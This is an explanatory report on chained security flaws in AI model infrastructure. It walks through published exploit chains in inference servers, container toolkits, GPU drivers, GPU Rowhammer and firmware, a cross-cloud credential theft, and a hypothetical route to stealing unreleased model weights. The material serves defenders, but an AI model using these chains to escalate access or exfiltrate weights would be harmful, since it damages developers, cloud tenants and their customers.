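# Chained vulnerabilities in distributed AI training and deployment infrastructure

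## Vulnerability chains and the infrastructure behind an AI model

A vulnerability chain is a sequence of weaknesses in computer systems in which each step gives the attacker what the next one needs. Security teams mostly find, rate and repair weaknesses one at a time, and a weakness that gives an attacker very little on its own tends to be rated low and repaired late. But several low-rated weaknesses can together compromise what an organization was trying to protect. The infrastructure behind AI models leaves a lot of room for chains. Developers process data and train, test and serve models on machines that belong to several companies, use several kinds of chip and run software from a very large number of outside suppliers. An attacker can take each step in a different part of this infrastructure, and the people who run each part may see only the step that happened there.

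### Terms and notation

A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or configuration that lets somebody do what the owner of a system did not intend. An exploit is the technique or program that uses the flaw. A flaw can be real but useless to an attacker who cannot reach the component that contains it. Privilege is what a user or program is allowed to do on a system. An ordinary account can read its own files, while the administrator's account can read everybody's files and change the system itself. Privilege escalation is a move from the first level of access to the second.

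A trust boundary is a place where one component accepts data, code or identity from another that it does not control. Examples include a web service reading a customer's request, a training job installing a package written by outside developers, and a cloud accepting a login that another company has verified. Many vulnerabilities result from a false assumption at such a boundary, for example that a file contains only numbers, or that only the billing program holds a certain key.

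Each step s of an attack has a precondition pre(s), the capabilities the attacker needs to take it, and a postcondition post(s), the capabilities the attacker gains from it. An attacker who starts with the set of capabilities C₀ can take step s₁ if C₀ contains pre(s₁), and then has C₁ = C₀ ∪ post(s₁). A sequence s₁, …, sₙ is a chain to a goal if the attacker has each step's precondition before taking it, if the goal is in Cₙ, the set after the last step, and if no single step from C₀ would have reached the goal. An attack graph maps all such sequences in a given system.

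Under this definition, a step has no fixed value. "Can read one configuration file" is a nearly worthless postcondition if the file contains display settings, but a decisive one if it contains a password. Using the union sign also assumes that the attacker never loses anything gained along the way, although real attackers do when credentials expire or machines restart. The notation therefore overestimates what attackers can do, which is safer for a defender than underestimating it, but means that some of the listed chains would fail in practice.

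### One model, five stages

The first stage in building a language model and serving it to customers is data processing. Engineers collect text, images and code, remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material. They typically use Apache Spark or Ray, two open-source frameworks that spread a program over many machines, and run them on ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside large storage systems. The developer owns the processing code, but a cloud provider often owns the machines, and much of the data comes from third parties.

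In the next stage, training, researchers write the model in PyTorch, an open-source library that passes the arithmetic to the chip maker's own low-level code. Thousands of accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic, train the model together. They may be graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A network of fast links and switches, called the fabric, carries partial results between them. Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns workloads to machines, commonly starts the jobs and restarts them after a failure. The job periodically saves the weights, the numbers that the model has learned, to storage. The developer's researchers control the job, while whoever runs the data centre controls the machines and the fabric.

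During evaluation, staff ask the model questions and, if it can write programs or use tools, let it act inside isolated test environments. The accelerators are the same kinds as before, but the software is more varied and includes test harnesses, grading scripts and sandboxes, some of them from outside organizations that test models for the developer. Security depends heavily on the isolation at this stage because the test environments run code that the model has just written.

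The approved version then goes into a registry, from which later stages fetch models by name and version. The software may be MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking models, or a hosted service such as Hugging Face. The hardware is mostly storage servers, and the owner is either the developer or the hosting company.

To serve a model, an inference engine such as vLLM or Nvidia's Triton Inference Server loads the weights onto accelerators, groups requests from many users and returns the answers, while Kubernetes adds and removes copies as demand changes. The machines may belong to the developer, a cloud provider or a customer. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that a model often runs in a different environment from the one in which it was trained. Engineers therefore often compress the model or store its numbers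 at lower precision before deployment, and Smith and Ingram count this conversion as a separate attack surface. If engineers convert the model after evaluation, customers use a file that the evaluators did not test.

An artifact is a file that one stage produces and another uses, such as a package, a container image, a dataset or a model. Each handover of an artifact is a trust boundary, and the receiving team can seldom check everything the sender did.

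### The layers of one machine

The stages run in sequence. Each machine at each stage also has a stack of layers, and different people look after different parts of the stack.

| Layer | Typical components | Who usually maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Chat interface, agents, databases, research notebooks | The developer or its customers |
| Framework | PyTorch, Ray, vLLM, Triton | Open-source projects, chip makers, the developer |
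| Container and orchestration | Containers, Kubernetes | The developer or the cloud provider |
| Operating system and driver | Linux, accelerator and network drivers | The cloud provider, Linux distributors, chip makers |
| Firmware and hardware | Accelerators, memory, network cards, management controllers | Chip and server makers, the data-centre operator |

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and restricts what the program can see of the machine. Containers on one machine normally share its operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than separate computers are. A breach of this isolation is called a container escape. A driver is the part of the operating system that passes a program's instructions to a device. Drivers typically have high privileges but take requests from programs with low privileges, so every accelerated workload crosses a trust boundary.

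A service credential is a key or token that one program uses to prove its identity to another. Anyone who copies it can usually impersonate that program. The control plane is the set of services that start, configure and authorize workloads, such as the Kubernetes API server. Anyone with wide authority over the control plane controls every machine it manages. The lowest layer is the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board. The operator uses it to switch the machine on, read its sensors and replace its firmware, even while the operating system is off.

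### Several clouds and several chips

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented example of how mixed this infrastructure is, because it published a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the filing that the company rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also uses Nvidia GPUs that belong to SpaceX. A Wall Street Journal account quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* adds two smaller cloud providers, Nscale and Lambda, bringing the total to at least six suppliers. Anthropic is also beginning to lease data centres of its own, though outside partners will manage the buildings.

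The chips are Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Anthropic describes all this capacity as "a single, fungible pool", according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, and its own orchestration software assigns workloads to chips. Such software is in effect another control plane on top of those the individual clouds run, and it needs some authority in each cloud to work.

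Training and serving also share machines. Project Rainier, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to a person familiar with it cited in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Most of its chips answer customers' requests. In the evening Anthropic switches some of them to training, then pauses those runs during the day when demand returns. Anything an intruder leaves on a machine while it is serving customers could therefore affect training that night unless the operator clears it first. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's total computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to the company's estimate in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of the rest paid for research and development, which outsiders never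 see.

Ownership at the serving end is no simpler. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, the model marketplaces of the three large clouds. Amazon and Google handled 47% of its sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and they also supply its computing power, invest in it and compete with it. Amazon advertises that its cloud customers can reach Anthropic's own platform through their existing accounts, with no additional credentials. This is convenient, but it also creates a classic trust boundary, because an identity that one company issues gives access to a service that another company built.

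Each chip family brings its own low-level software. Nvidia has CUDA, AMD has ROCm, and Trainium has its own compiler. Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* reports that an Anthropic employee found a flaw in an early version of that compiler within a weekend, though the article does not call it a security flaw. New software stacks can now arrive quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Anthropic told investors that one of its models did the software work for a new AMD chip in about three days, down from the usual six to twelve months. The claim covers only one part of running one model, and it comes from a company selling shares. Still, a defender who updates the component inventory once a quarter would be wise to take it seriously.

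There is less evidence about other developers, but it supports the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has received AMD racks and that Meta uses Google's TPUs in production. OpenAI has also announced its own chips and intends to buy Google's, though the evidence for the planned purchase is a single unnamed source that Mint cites via Bloomberg. An analyst in the same article thinks that only the biggest AI companies have the resources to move between chip platforms. Four-chip fleets are therefore limited to a handful of firms, and far more firms rely on other people's machines and packages.

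### Four levels of access

Attackers combined flaws long before there were large AI models. The systematic treatment of the practice for AI systems begins with Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge". The authors describe it, to the best of their knowledge, as the first methodical effort to categorize system attacks and defences for AI, by which they mean attacks on the software and hardware around a model as opposed to attacks on the learning algorithm. They arrange these attacks along the phases of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real intruders behave. Their subject is the compound AI system, a product that joins several models to databases and tools, and they divide it into an application, a software and a hardware layer. (The table above splits their software layer into three.)

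The survey sorts attackers by what they can touch:

- Remote software access. The attacker can only send requests over the network, as any customer can.
- Privileged software access. The attacker controls the operating system, the firmware or the hypervisor, which is the program that divides one machine among several virtual ones. A dishonest cloud administrator is in this position, and so is an outsider who has escalated privileges.
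- Digital hardware access. The attacker can read measurements from the hardware, such as performance counters, or infer from timing what another workload on the same chip is doing.
- Physical hardware access. The attacker has the machine at hand and can read out its memory or attach equipment to it. This is common for devices in the field and, in the authors' view, infeasible for a model that a cloud hosts.

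The paper ranks these from weakest to strongest, but reaching one level does not always require holding the one below it. A tenant (a customer whose workloads share hardware with those of other customers) may reach the third level without having held the second, by renting space on the right machine.

The ranking matters because defenders set a published attack aside if its threat model, the list of assumptions about what the attacker has, looks unrealistic for their own system. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this is unsafe, because a step in one layer can give the attacker what an attack in another layer assumes. In the notation above, a threat model is a precondition, and another attack's postcondition may satisfy it. A weaker attacker can then carry out an attack that seemed to require a stronger attacker.

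Their clearest case concerns a company whose chatbot draws its answers from an internal knowledge database. An earlier attack spread misinformation by planting false entries in such a database, but it assumed that the attacker was allowed to add entries. If an administrator must approve every entry, that assumption fails and the attack looks harmless. However, LangChain, a widely used framework for building such chatbots, once had a flaw that let text from a user act as a database command. An attacker without any privileges could use that flaw to write to the database, which made the original attack possible again. Another case concerns model theft. An attacker cannot simply read the weights out of memory in the cloud, but with digital hardware access might still infer the model's layer structure from hardware activity, and then train an imitation on the model's answers to ordinary queries.

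The 2024 argument is qualitative. Its cases combine steps that separate papers had established, which is weaker evidence than a working sequence. Some of the survey's further scenarios also begin with physical access, so they do not show that a weak attacker could gain much. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, partly closes this gap by demonstrating two composed attacks. It also reduces the four attacker levels to three: remote, privileged and hardware. In effect, it gives preconditions and postconditions for moving between them. A remote attacker becomes a privileged one by breaching access controls or escalating privileges, and a privileged attacker becomes a hardware attacker by gaining the use of performance counters or precise timers.

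The survey also lists six parties with a stake in one system: the hardware manufacturer, the platform owner, the training data owner, the model owner, the user who supplies the queries and the developers of third-party software. It concludes that having so many owners makes it hard to propose any single defence.

### A three-step example

A hypothetical company serves a small model whose weights it has published, and keeps a larger, unreleased model in its registry. The attacker is an ordinary customer of the small model who wants a copy of the large one.

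The first weakness is in the serving framework, which handles a certain field in a customer's request as if it could contain only plain settings. A customer can use the field to run a program inside the serving container. The precondition is a customer account, and the postcondition is code running in that container. The weakness doesn't let the program get out of the container, and the only model inside is one that anyone may download.

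The container also holds a service credential that it uses to report its health to the control plane. During an outage some months ago, an engineer widened the credential's permissions, assuming that only the serving program would ever hold it. The credential can now start jobs in the evaluation cluster, which runs in a different company's cloud. Exploiting this second weakness requires reading files in the serving container, which the attacker can do after the first step. The attacker can then run a job in the evaluation cluster, although no weights are stored there.

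The third weakness is that the registry grants read access to any job in the evaluation cluster, on the assumption that an evaluator started it. This hardly looks like a weakness, because evaluators have to load unreleased models. The precondition is a job in that cluster, and the postcondition is a copy of the large model's weights. A customer could not have taken this step from outside, and the first two steps could not have produced the weights without it.

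The serving team would have filed the first weakness as a bug in a container that held no secret model. The platform team would have filed the second as an untidy permission on an internal key. The registry team would have had nothing to file, because its access rule worked as designed. The theft appears in the registry's log as a permitted read from a permitted cluster.

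## Chains within one machine: application, container, driver, hardware

A customer's request to a hosted model enters a machine at the top of its software stack, and an attacker who starts there must cross several boundaries to reach the hardware. At each boundary, the developers of one component made assumptions about what the adjacent component would send. Researchers have found false assumptions at every boundary, most of them since 2024. The evidence is uneven, because some teams broke into a cloud company's running service, some worked on a single graphics card in a university laboratory, and some described the last step of an attack without demonstrating it.

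### Serving software

Triton, Nvidia's inference engine, hands each request to a backend, a module that runs models written for one framework. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a 2025 report from the cloud security company Wiz, covers the backend for Python models, which several other backends also use internally. This backend has one process that handles requests and another that runs the model. The two exchange data through a shared memory region with a long, unique name. Security depended on outsiders not knowing that name, but a very large request made the backend fail, and Triton then returned an error message containing the full name.

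On its own, this leak gives an attacker only a string of text, which is useless unless another component accepts it as proof of ownership. Triton did so through a feature that avoids copying large amounts of data over the network. A client can name a region of shared memory, and Triton will read inputs from it and write outputs to it. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client, so an attacker who supplied the leaked name could read and write the backend's private memory through ordinary requests, without an account.

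Wiz outlines two ways to get from there to running code on the server, both by corrupting the data that the two processes exchange, but it withheld the details. Readers therefore have to rely on Wiz's account for the takeover itself, although the first two steps are public and specific. Nvidia received the report on 15 May 2025 and published a fix on 4 August, in version 25.07. The three flaws in the chain were among more than a dozen Triton flaws that Nvidia patched at once, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. Dataconomy (2025) reported that one of the Wiz researchers said at the time that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the chain.

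A chain in vLLM also starts with an overly detailed error message. It became public in February 2026 as CVE-2026-22778, its number in a public catalogue of flaws. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses each time it starts, so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know where anything is. When a user sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library raised an error that contained a memory address, and vLLM passed the error on to the user. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, this leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needs from 4 billion to about 8.

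The second step uses a heap overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. The flaw is in the JPEG 2000 decoding code that vLLM takes from outside media libraries, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists it separately as CVE-2025-9951. The leaked address is useless by itself, but without it an attacker using the overflow would mostly be guessing. Together, the two flaws, which came from different groups of developers, let an outsider run commands on the server.

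According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), only servers that offer a video model are at risk, and vLLM requires no authentication by default. Enabling its API key does not prevent the attack, because one entry point processes a request before checking the key. Version 0.14.1 contains the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists no known exploitation, but that assessment dates from the day after disclosure, which is too early for it to be strong evidence.

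Large models often run as several processes, sometimes on several machines, and the inference engine has to pass messages between them. In *ShadowMQ*, a report from the security company Oligo, Lumelsky (2025) found that several engines read these messages with pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Loading a pickled object can run code that the object contains. The connections had no authentication, so anyone who could reach them over the network could send a message containing such code. The developers apparently assumed that only the engine's own processes could send messages, in which case using pickle would have been harmless.

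Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, which Meta fixed in October 2024. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, whose developers issued fixes in May and June 2025. Two other projects still had no complete fix in November 2025. The engines' developers had copied code from one another, sometimes line for line, and one engine's vulnerable file opens with a comment crediting vLLM as its source. Fixing the original does not fix the copies, and a copy has no CVE number until someone finds the flaw there.

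Lumelsky recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. He also found thousands of connections of this messaging type open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers. An open connection does not prove that the software behind it has the flaw. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's original flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The gap is unsurprising because the danger depends almost entirely on who can reach the connection.

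An intruder who is already inside can easily reach the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the advisory for vLLM's version, warns that an attacker who controls the primary machine of a deployment could use the flaw to compromise the other machines. The video chain could in principle give an attacker control of that primary machine. This combination is an inference from two separate advisories, and it would work only on an installation that still ran vLLM's older engine, which the project had replaced as the default by May 2025.

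### From the container to the host

An intruder who takes over serving software in this way usually ends up inside a container. The GPU and its driver belong to the host, the machine that runs the container, so Nvidia's Container Toolkit makes Nvidia's devices and libraries available inside the container as it starts. The toolkit does this with the host's privileges, before the container's normal restrictions take effect. Some of the files it handles come from the container image, the package from which the container starts, and many services let anyone supply the image.

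In September 2024 Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked that certain library files in the image were inside the container, then mounted them one after another. But mounting one could change where the next one led, so a specially prepared image could pass the check and still cause the toolkit to mount the host's entire file system inside the container.

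At first the attacker could only read the host's files. But Linux does not apply read-only restrictions to sockets, the endpoints through which programs exchange messages, and one socket on the host accepts commands for starting containers. An attacker could use it to start a container with full privileges and take over the host. So even this single flaw was a short chain, in which read access was enough to gain control.

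Nvidia shipped a fix within the month, but it was incomplete. The bypass received its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and only version 1.17.4 fixed both vulnerabilities, according to the technical details Wiz released. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's stronger form of container isolation, although the final step of the attack needed changes to work there on some Linux distributions. Amazon issued new machine images for its managed Kubernetes service, according to Wiz (2024).

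Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz submitted at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025. Each time a container starts, the toolkit runs a program called a hook on the host with root privileges (full control of the machine). The toolkit let the hook inherit settings that the image defines for its own programs, as if those settings could affect only the container. Some of them can make a program load additional code, and the hook would load that code from the image, so an attacker who controlled the image could gain root on the host in a single step.

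Nvidia fixed this flaw in July 2025 in toolkit version 1.17.8. Installations that used the Container Device Interface, another way of giving containers access to devices, were immune to the 2024 flaw but vulnerable to this one before version 1.17.5. Published advice conflicts for the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as vulnerable, while a summary of Nvidia's bulletins by ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, lists it as the fixed release. Defenders can instead check which toolkit version their machines run. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a July 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation but rates the technical impact as total.

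Both flaws require the attacker to control an image that the toolkit will start. Wiz stresses that internet exposure is irrelevant, so a team that patches its internet-facing machines first would leave some machines that need urgent repair until last. An intruder who has taken over a running Triton or vLLM container cannot use either flaw from there, because that container has already started. The intruder would first need permission to start new containers, or write access to the place where the company stores its images. On a service that runs customers' own containers, anyone who signs up can supply such an image.

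Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two Wiz researchers, used the 2024 flaw on two such services. One of them, Replicate, hosts models that its users package as containers. The pair escaped from a malicious container to the host, where they found a password for a central database that Replicate used as its job queue. Prompts and predictions for public and private models passed through this queue, so an attacker could have read or interfered with them.

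At Paperspace, a service of the cloud company DigitalOcean, the host held Kubernetes credentials with broad permissions. With these the researchers could list more than 700 machines, and they say they could also have reached other customers' models, source code and secrets. The query on their slides appears to concern Riancho's own test container, so their claim of wider access seems to rest on the credentials' permissions rather than on any actual theft. In both cases the container escape was a middle step in the chain, and most of the damage would have come from a credential found on the host. Wiz worked with both companies and Nvidia on the fixes.

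### The GPU driver

An intruder in a serving container can normally send requests to the GPU driver, because the container needs the driver to run the model. Driver flaws, unlike the toolkit flaws, can therefore be chained directly to the serving flaws.

*CUDA de Grâce* (Palmiotti and Lovejoy, 2025), a Hexacon security conference talk by two members of IBM's X-Force Offensive Research team, showed that Nvidia's driver could release the same memory twice if two operations overlapped in time. The system may then give that memory to two users, and if one is an attacker, they can overwrite data that the driver depends on. Palmiotti and Lovejoy used this flaw to escape from a container and take control of the host in a live Azure AI environment.

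This is one of the more serious results for AI clouds, but the evidence is weaker than for the toolkit flaws. This account relies on a third party's summary of the talk, and the summary gives no CVE number, so defenders cannot match the finding to a patch. The summary also mentions attacks on other tenants, which control of a shared host would make possible, but the demonstration it describes goes no further than the host.

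### Errors in GPU memory

Software at every layer relies on data in memory staying the same until a program writes to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. If a program activates one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows, which occasionally flips a bit there. Chips refresh every row many times a second to restore the charge, and many also refresh the neighbours of busy rows early. An attack called Rowhammer gets around these protections with fast, carefully timed access. Researchers have known about it on CPUs for more than a decade.

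In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. GPU memory takes up to four times as long to respond as CPU memory, so a simple adaptation of the CPU attack activates rows too rarely to flip any bits. The team spread the work over many parallel threads, which raised the rate about fivefold, close to the theoretical limit of 500,000 activations per refresh period. They attacked four memory banks (separately addressed sections of a chip) and flipped eight bits in total.

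Eight bits in 48 GB may sound harmless, but a model stored as 16-bit numbers is very sensitive to some of its bits. Such a number has a sign bit s, five bits that form an exponent e, and ten bits that form a fraction f. Its value is normally

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f/1024).

If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, e rises by 16 and the number is multiplied by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the weights around it. A single such flip cut accuracy by 56% to 80% in the five image-recognition models the team tested.

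The attack works only if the attacker's data and the victim's are in the same memory bank, which can happen when a cloud lets several customers take turns on one GPU. The operator must also have switched off ECC, which stores extra bits so the hardware can correct small errors. The attacker can use the attack for sabotage, but learns nothing and gains no further access.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, removed that last limit. Programs on a GPU cannot normally see each other's data because each has its own page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical locations. Nvidia's GPUs keep these tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them. The team placed an entry from their own program's page tables where they knew a bit would flip, and arranged memory so that the flip made the entry point to another page table. The program could then edit its own translations,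 and so read or change everything in GPU memory.

The researchers used this access to copy secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and to read the weights of a language model. They also changed one branch in the code of Nvidia's matrix library, which reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to 0. This did not alter the weights, so an operator who compared them with a clean copy would find no difference.

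The final part of the attack moves from the GPU to the host. A component called the IOMMU limits the GPU to writing only the parts of the computer's main memory that it needs. Some of these parts hold data that the GPU driver uses without checking. The team corrupted this data, which caused the driver to write outside its own memory, and so obtained a root shell, a command line with full control of the host. The IOMMU worked as designed, but the driver's developers had assumed that anything the GPU was allowed to write would be safe to use. The attack needs no second tenant, so it also works against a machine with only one owner.

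GDDRHammer and GeForge, two related attacks from the spring of 2026, work only if the IOMMU is switched off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to the account in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. heise online's *GPUBreach* adds that GeForge can open a root shell and GDDRHammer cannot. Andrew Kwong, a co-author of the GDDRHammer paper, nevertheless says the attack completely compromises the machine, because it gives access to all of the CPU's memory. The two descriptions are probably compatible, since an attacker who can rewrite all of main memory hardly needs a shell.

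It is less clear how much this matters for large AI clusters. The A6000 is a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. Nvidia's main data-centre accelerators use a different type of memory, high-bandwidth memory, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on GPUs with this memory. Their study also leaves out the two Nvidia features that split such a GPU between customers. However, they point out that Nvidia's security notice suggests that several later generations of its GPUs may be vulnerable.

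Nvidia recommends ECC as the main defence, and it looked sufficient until *GPUThor*, published in September 2026, reported up to 23,500 times as many flipped bits as earlier GPU attacks and concluded that ECC is not a secure defence. Error-correcting codes typically repair one wrong bit in a block of data, so with enough flips some blocks will contain more errors than the code can handle. ECC can also slow a GPU with GDDR memory by up to 10% and takes 6% of its memory capacity, which gives operators a reason to leave it off. Lin and colleagues observed two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. Switching ECC on still seems sensible, and *GPUThor* is only one recent paper, but an operator who enabled ECC in 2025 and considered the problem solved has reason to reassess.

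After the GPUBreach team disclosed its findings in November 2025, Nvidia replied that it might update its notice. Google paid a $600 reward, which heise online compares with the $43,000 Google sometimes pays for serious flaws in Chrome. The low reward suggests that Google saw no urgent threat to its own cloud, but it is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Firmware that outlasts a tenant

An intruder with root on a rented server would normally lose that access when the provider wipes the machine for the next customer. But on many servers, root on the host is enough to replace the management controller's firmware, which reinstalling the operating system does not affect. A provider that wipes only the disks is therefore assuming that the previous customer did not change this firmware.

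Eclypsium, a firmware security company, tested this on a live service in 2019. Its researchers rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to the controller's firmware, added a user account to the controller and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling factory firmware on its controllers before giving servers to other customers.

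The altered bit did nothing, so the test showed only that a change can survive. Hostile code there would be powerful, though, because the controller has authority over the rest of the server. The same concern applies to any GPU server that a provider rents out whole. It may also apply within one company, for example at Project Rainier, because reinstalling the operating system between serving and training would not remove hostile code from a controller.

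### From a request to the firmware

The table sets out the precondition and postcondition of each step, together with the setting in which researchers showed it.

| Step | The attacker needs | The attacker gains | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton chain | Network access to the server | The backend's private memory, then code on the server | Two steps described in detail, the last only proposed |
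| vLLM chain | Network access to a server with a video model | Code on the server | Security advisory |
| ShadowMQ flaws | A way to reach the engine's internal messages | Code on the receiving machine | Demonstrations on two engines |
| Container Toolkit, 2024 | Control of a container image | The host | Live services at Replicate and DigitalOcean |
| Container Toolkit, 2025 | Control of a container image | The host | Demonstration by Wiz |
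| GPU driver flaw | Code in a container with GPU access | The host | Live Azure environment, in a third party's summary |
| GPUBreach | An ordinary program on an A6000 with ECC off | All GPU memory, then the host | Laboratory |
| Controller firmware | Root on a physical server | A presence that survives a change of tenant | Live IBM service, with a harmless change |

In theory, the most direct route begins with an outsider exploiting a flaw to take over the serving software, which already has access to the driver. The attacker then uses a driver flaw to become root on the host and alters the controller's firmware. None of the researchers above ran these steps in sequence. The route also requires every component to be unpatched at the same time, and Triton's developers had fixed their part two months before the driver talk. Many clouds also run containers inside virtual machines, which interrupt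 the route because root in a virtual machine does not normally give access to the physical server's controller.

GPUBreach offers an alternative to the driver flaw, and because GPUBreach exploits a physical weakness, no software patch can fully remove it. But it needs a particular kind of card in a particular configuration. A customer who rents GPU time can choose the card, while an attacker who arrives through a serving flaw has to use whatever card the server has.

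In the work on live services at Replicate, DigitalOcean and IBM, the researchers began as customers allowed to run their own code, so they did not have to break through the application layer first. The Azure work appears to have begun the same way. For a provider that rents out GPUs, the first precondition in most of these chains is therefore a paid account. If a company only answers requests to its own model, an outsider still has to get through the serving software to reach the layers below.

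## Chains between clouds and organizations: credentials, packages, models and datasets

An attacker with root on a host in one cloud has no direct way into a machine at another company, because the two share no memory, driver or operating system. But two kinds of things pass between such environments every day: identities that the second environment accepts, such as keys, tokens or logins, and artifacts that it fetches and uses.

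An attacker who uses a credential to move between clouds or organizations must read it and reach a service that accepts it before it expires. The attacker then has whatever permissions the owner attached to it. An attacker who uses an artifact, such as a package, model or dataset, needs write access to a place from which other people fetch files. The victims' machines then download and run the attacker's code, usually at a time the attacker does not choose. Either method can enable the other, because a stolen key may allow its holder to publish packages, and a malicious package may steal keys.

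### From a workload's token to another cloud

Kubernetes runs containers in groups of one or more, called pods. By default, it gives every pod a service account token, a file that programs in the pod can use to identify themselves to the cluster's API server. An intruder who takes over a container can usually read this file. If the service account has permission to read the cluster's secrets, the intruder can get the passwords and keys that Kubernetes stores for its workloads, and some of these may give access to accounts in other clouds.

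Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, describes almost the whole route on a live service. SAP AI Core lets SAP's customers train and run models, so the Wiz researchers, who began as customers with basic permissions, could run their own code in a pod. A proxy next to the pod restricted its network traffic, and another component rejected new pods with dangerous settings, such as running as root. But that component allowed a pod to run under the proxy's user identity, which the network rules exempted. SAP's design relied on only the proxy having that identity.

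This first weakness gave the researchers access only to an internal network. Several services there required no login, apparently because SAP trusted anything that could reach them. A logging service returned its own configuration, including AWS keys. Six file stores held code and training data, sorted by customer. The most damaging was Tiller, part of an old version of Helm, which installs software on Kubernetes. Tiller disclosed credentials for SAP's internal stores of container images and other artifacts. It also accepted installation requests, and the researchers used it to start a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

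With those rights, the researchers could read the secrets of SAP's customers. Customers had given AI Core keys to their AWS storage, SAP databases and Docker Hub accounts so that the service could fetch data and images. The researchers retrieved their own account's keys in plain text, and the same rights covered every other customer's keys. They also found a key that SAP used to read and write container images at Google. An attacker could therefore have moved from SAP's environment into customers' accounts elsewhere, or into Google to alter images that SAP's machines would later start.

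Wiz proved that it could access keys for other clouds, but it did not use them to enter those clouds, and it reports that no customer data was compromised. That the keys would have allowed an intrusion is therefore an inference, though a very likely one. SAP released its first fix in February 2024, and the researchers bypassed it in less than two weeks using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything they reported by 15 May. Wiz concludes that if the internal services had required authentication, the network bypass would have been a minor incident.

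In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw suspicious activity that might have been theft of these tokens in 22% of cloud environments. It also reports that attackers' operations against Kubernetes rose by 282% in a year, but that is a poor estimate of the growth in token theft. The figure matches the rise in the team's alerts related to token theft, from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025. But 275,210 of the 2025 alerts came in December, when attackers were exploiting React2Shell, a newly disclosed flaw in a popular web framework. Without December in either year, the rise is 70%. The 50 customers with the most alerts also account for 97.6% of the total, so a few large or noisy networks may drive the trend.

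Unit 42 also traced an intrusion at a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025. The attackers, whom it links to North Korea, took over a developer's workstation and used the developer's open cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster. From there they obtained the token of an account that managed deployments. The account's very broad permissions let them read secrets, move into the exchange's cloud systems and steal millions.

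Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a theft so similar that it may be the same one. The attackers used the token to reach a database password in a pod's settings, then used the database to reset the passwords of valuable customer accounts. Neither report concerns an AI company, but AI developers use the same Kubernetes tokens, and their deployment systems need similar permissions.

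### Administrator in eight minutes

An attack can start from a credential with limited permissions. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an attack that their team at the security company Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The victim had left valid keys among documents for an AI system in publicly readable AWS storage. The storage had names typical of AI tools, which the attacker was searching for.

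The keys belonged to a user who could read much of the account and edit Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on request. This user was not an administrator, but one existing function ran with an administrator's permissions. Whoever set this up presumably saw editing a function and administering the account as separate powers. The attacker replaced the function's code with code that issued new keys for an administrator. It took eight minutes to get from the stolen keys to successful execution.

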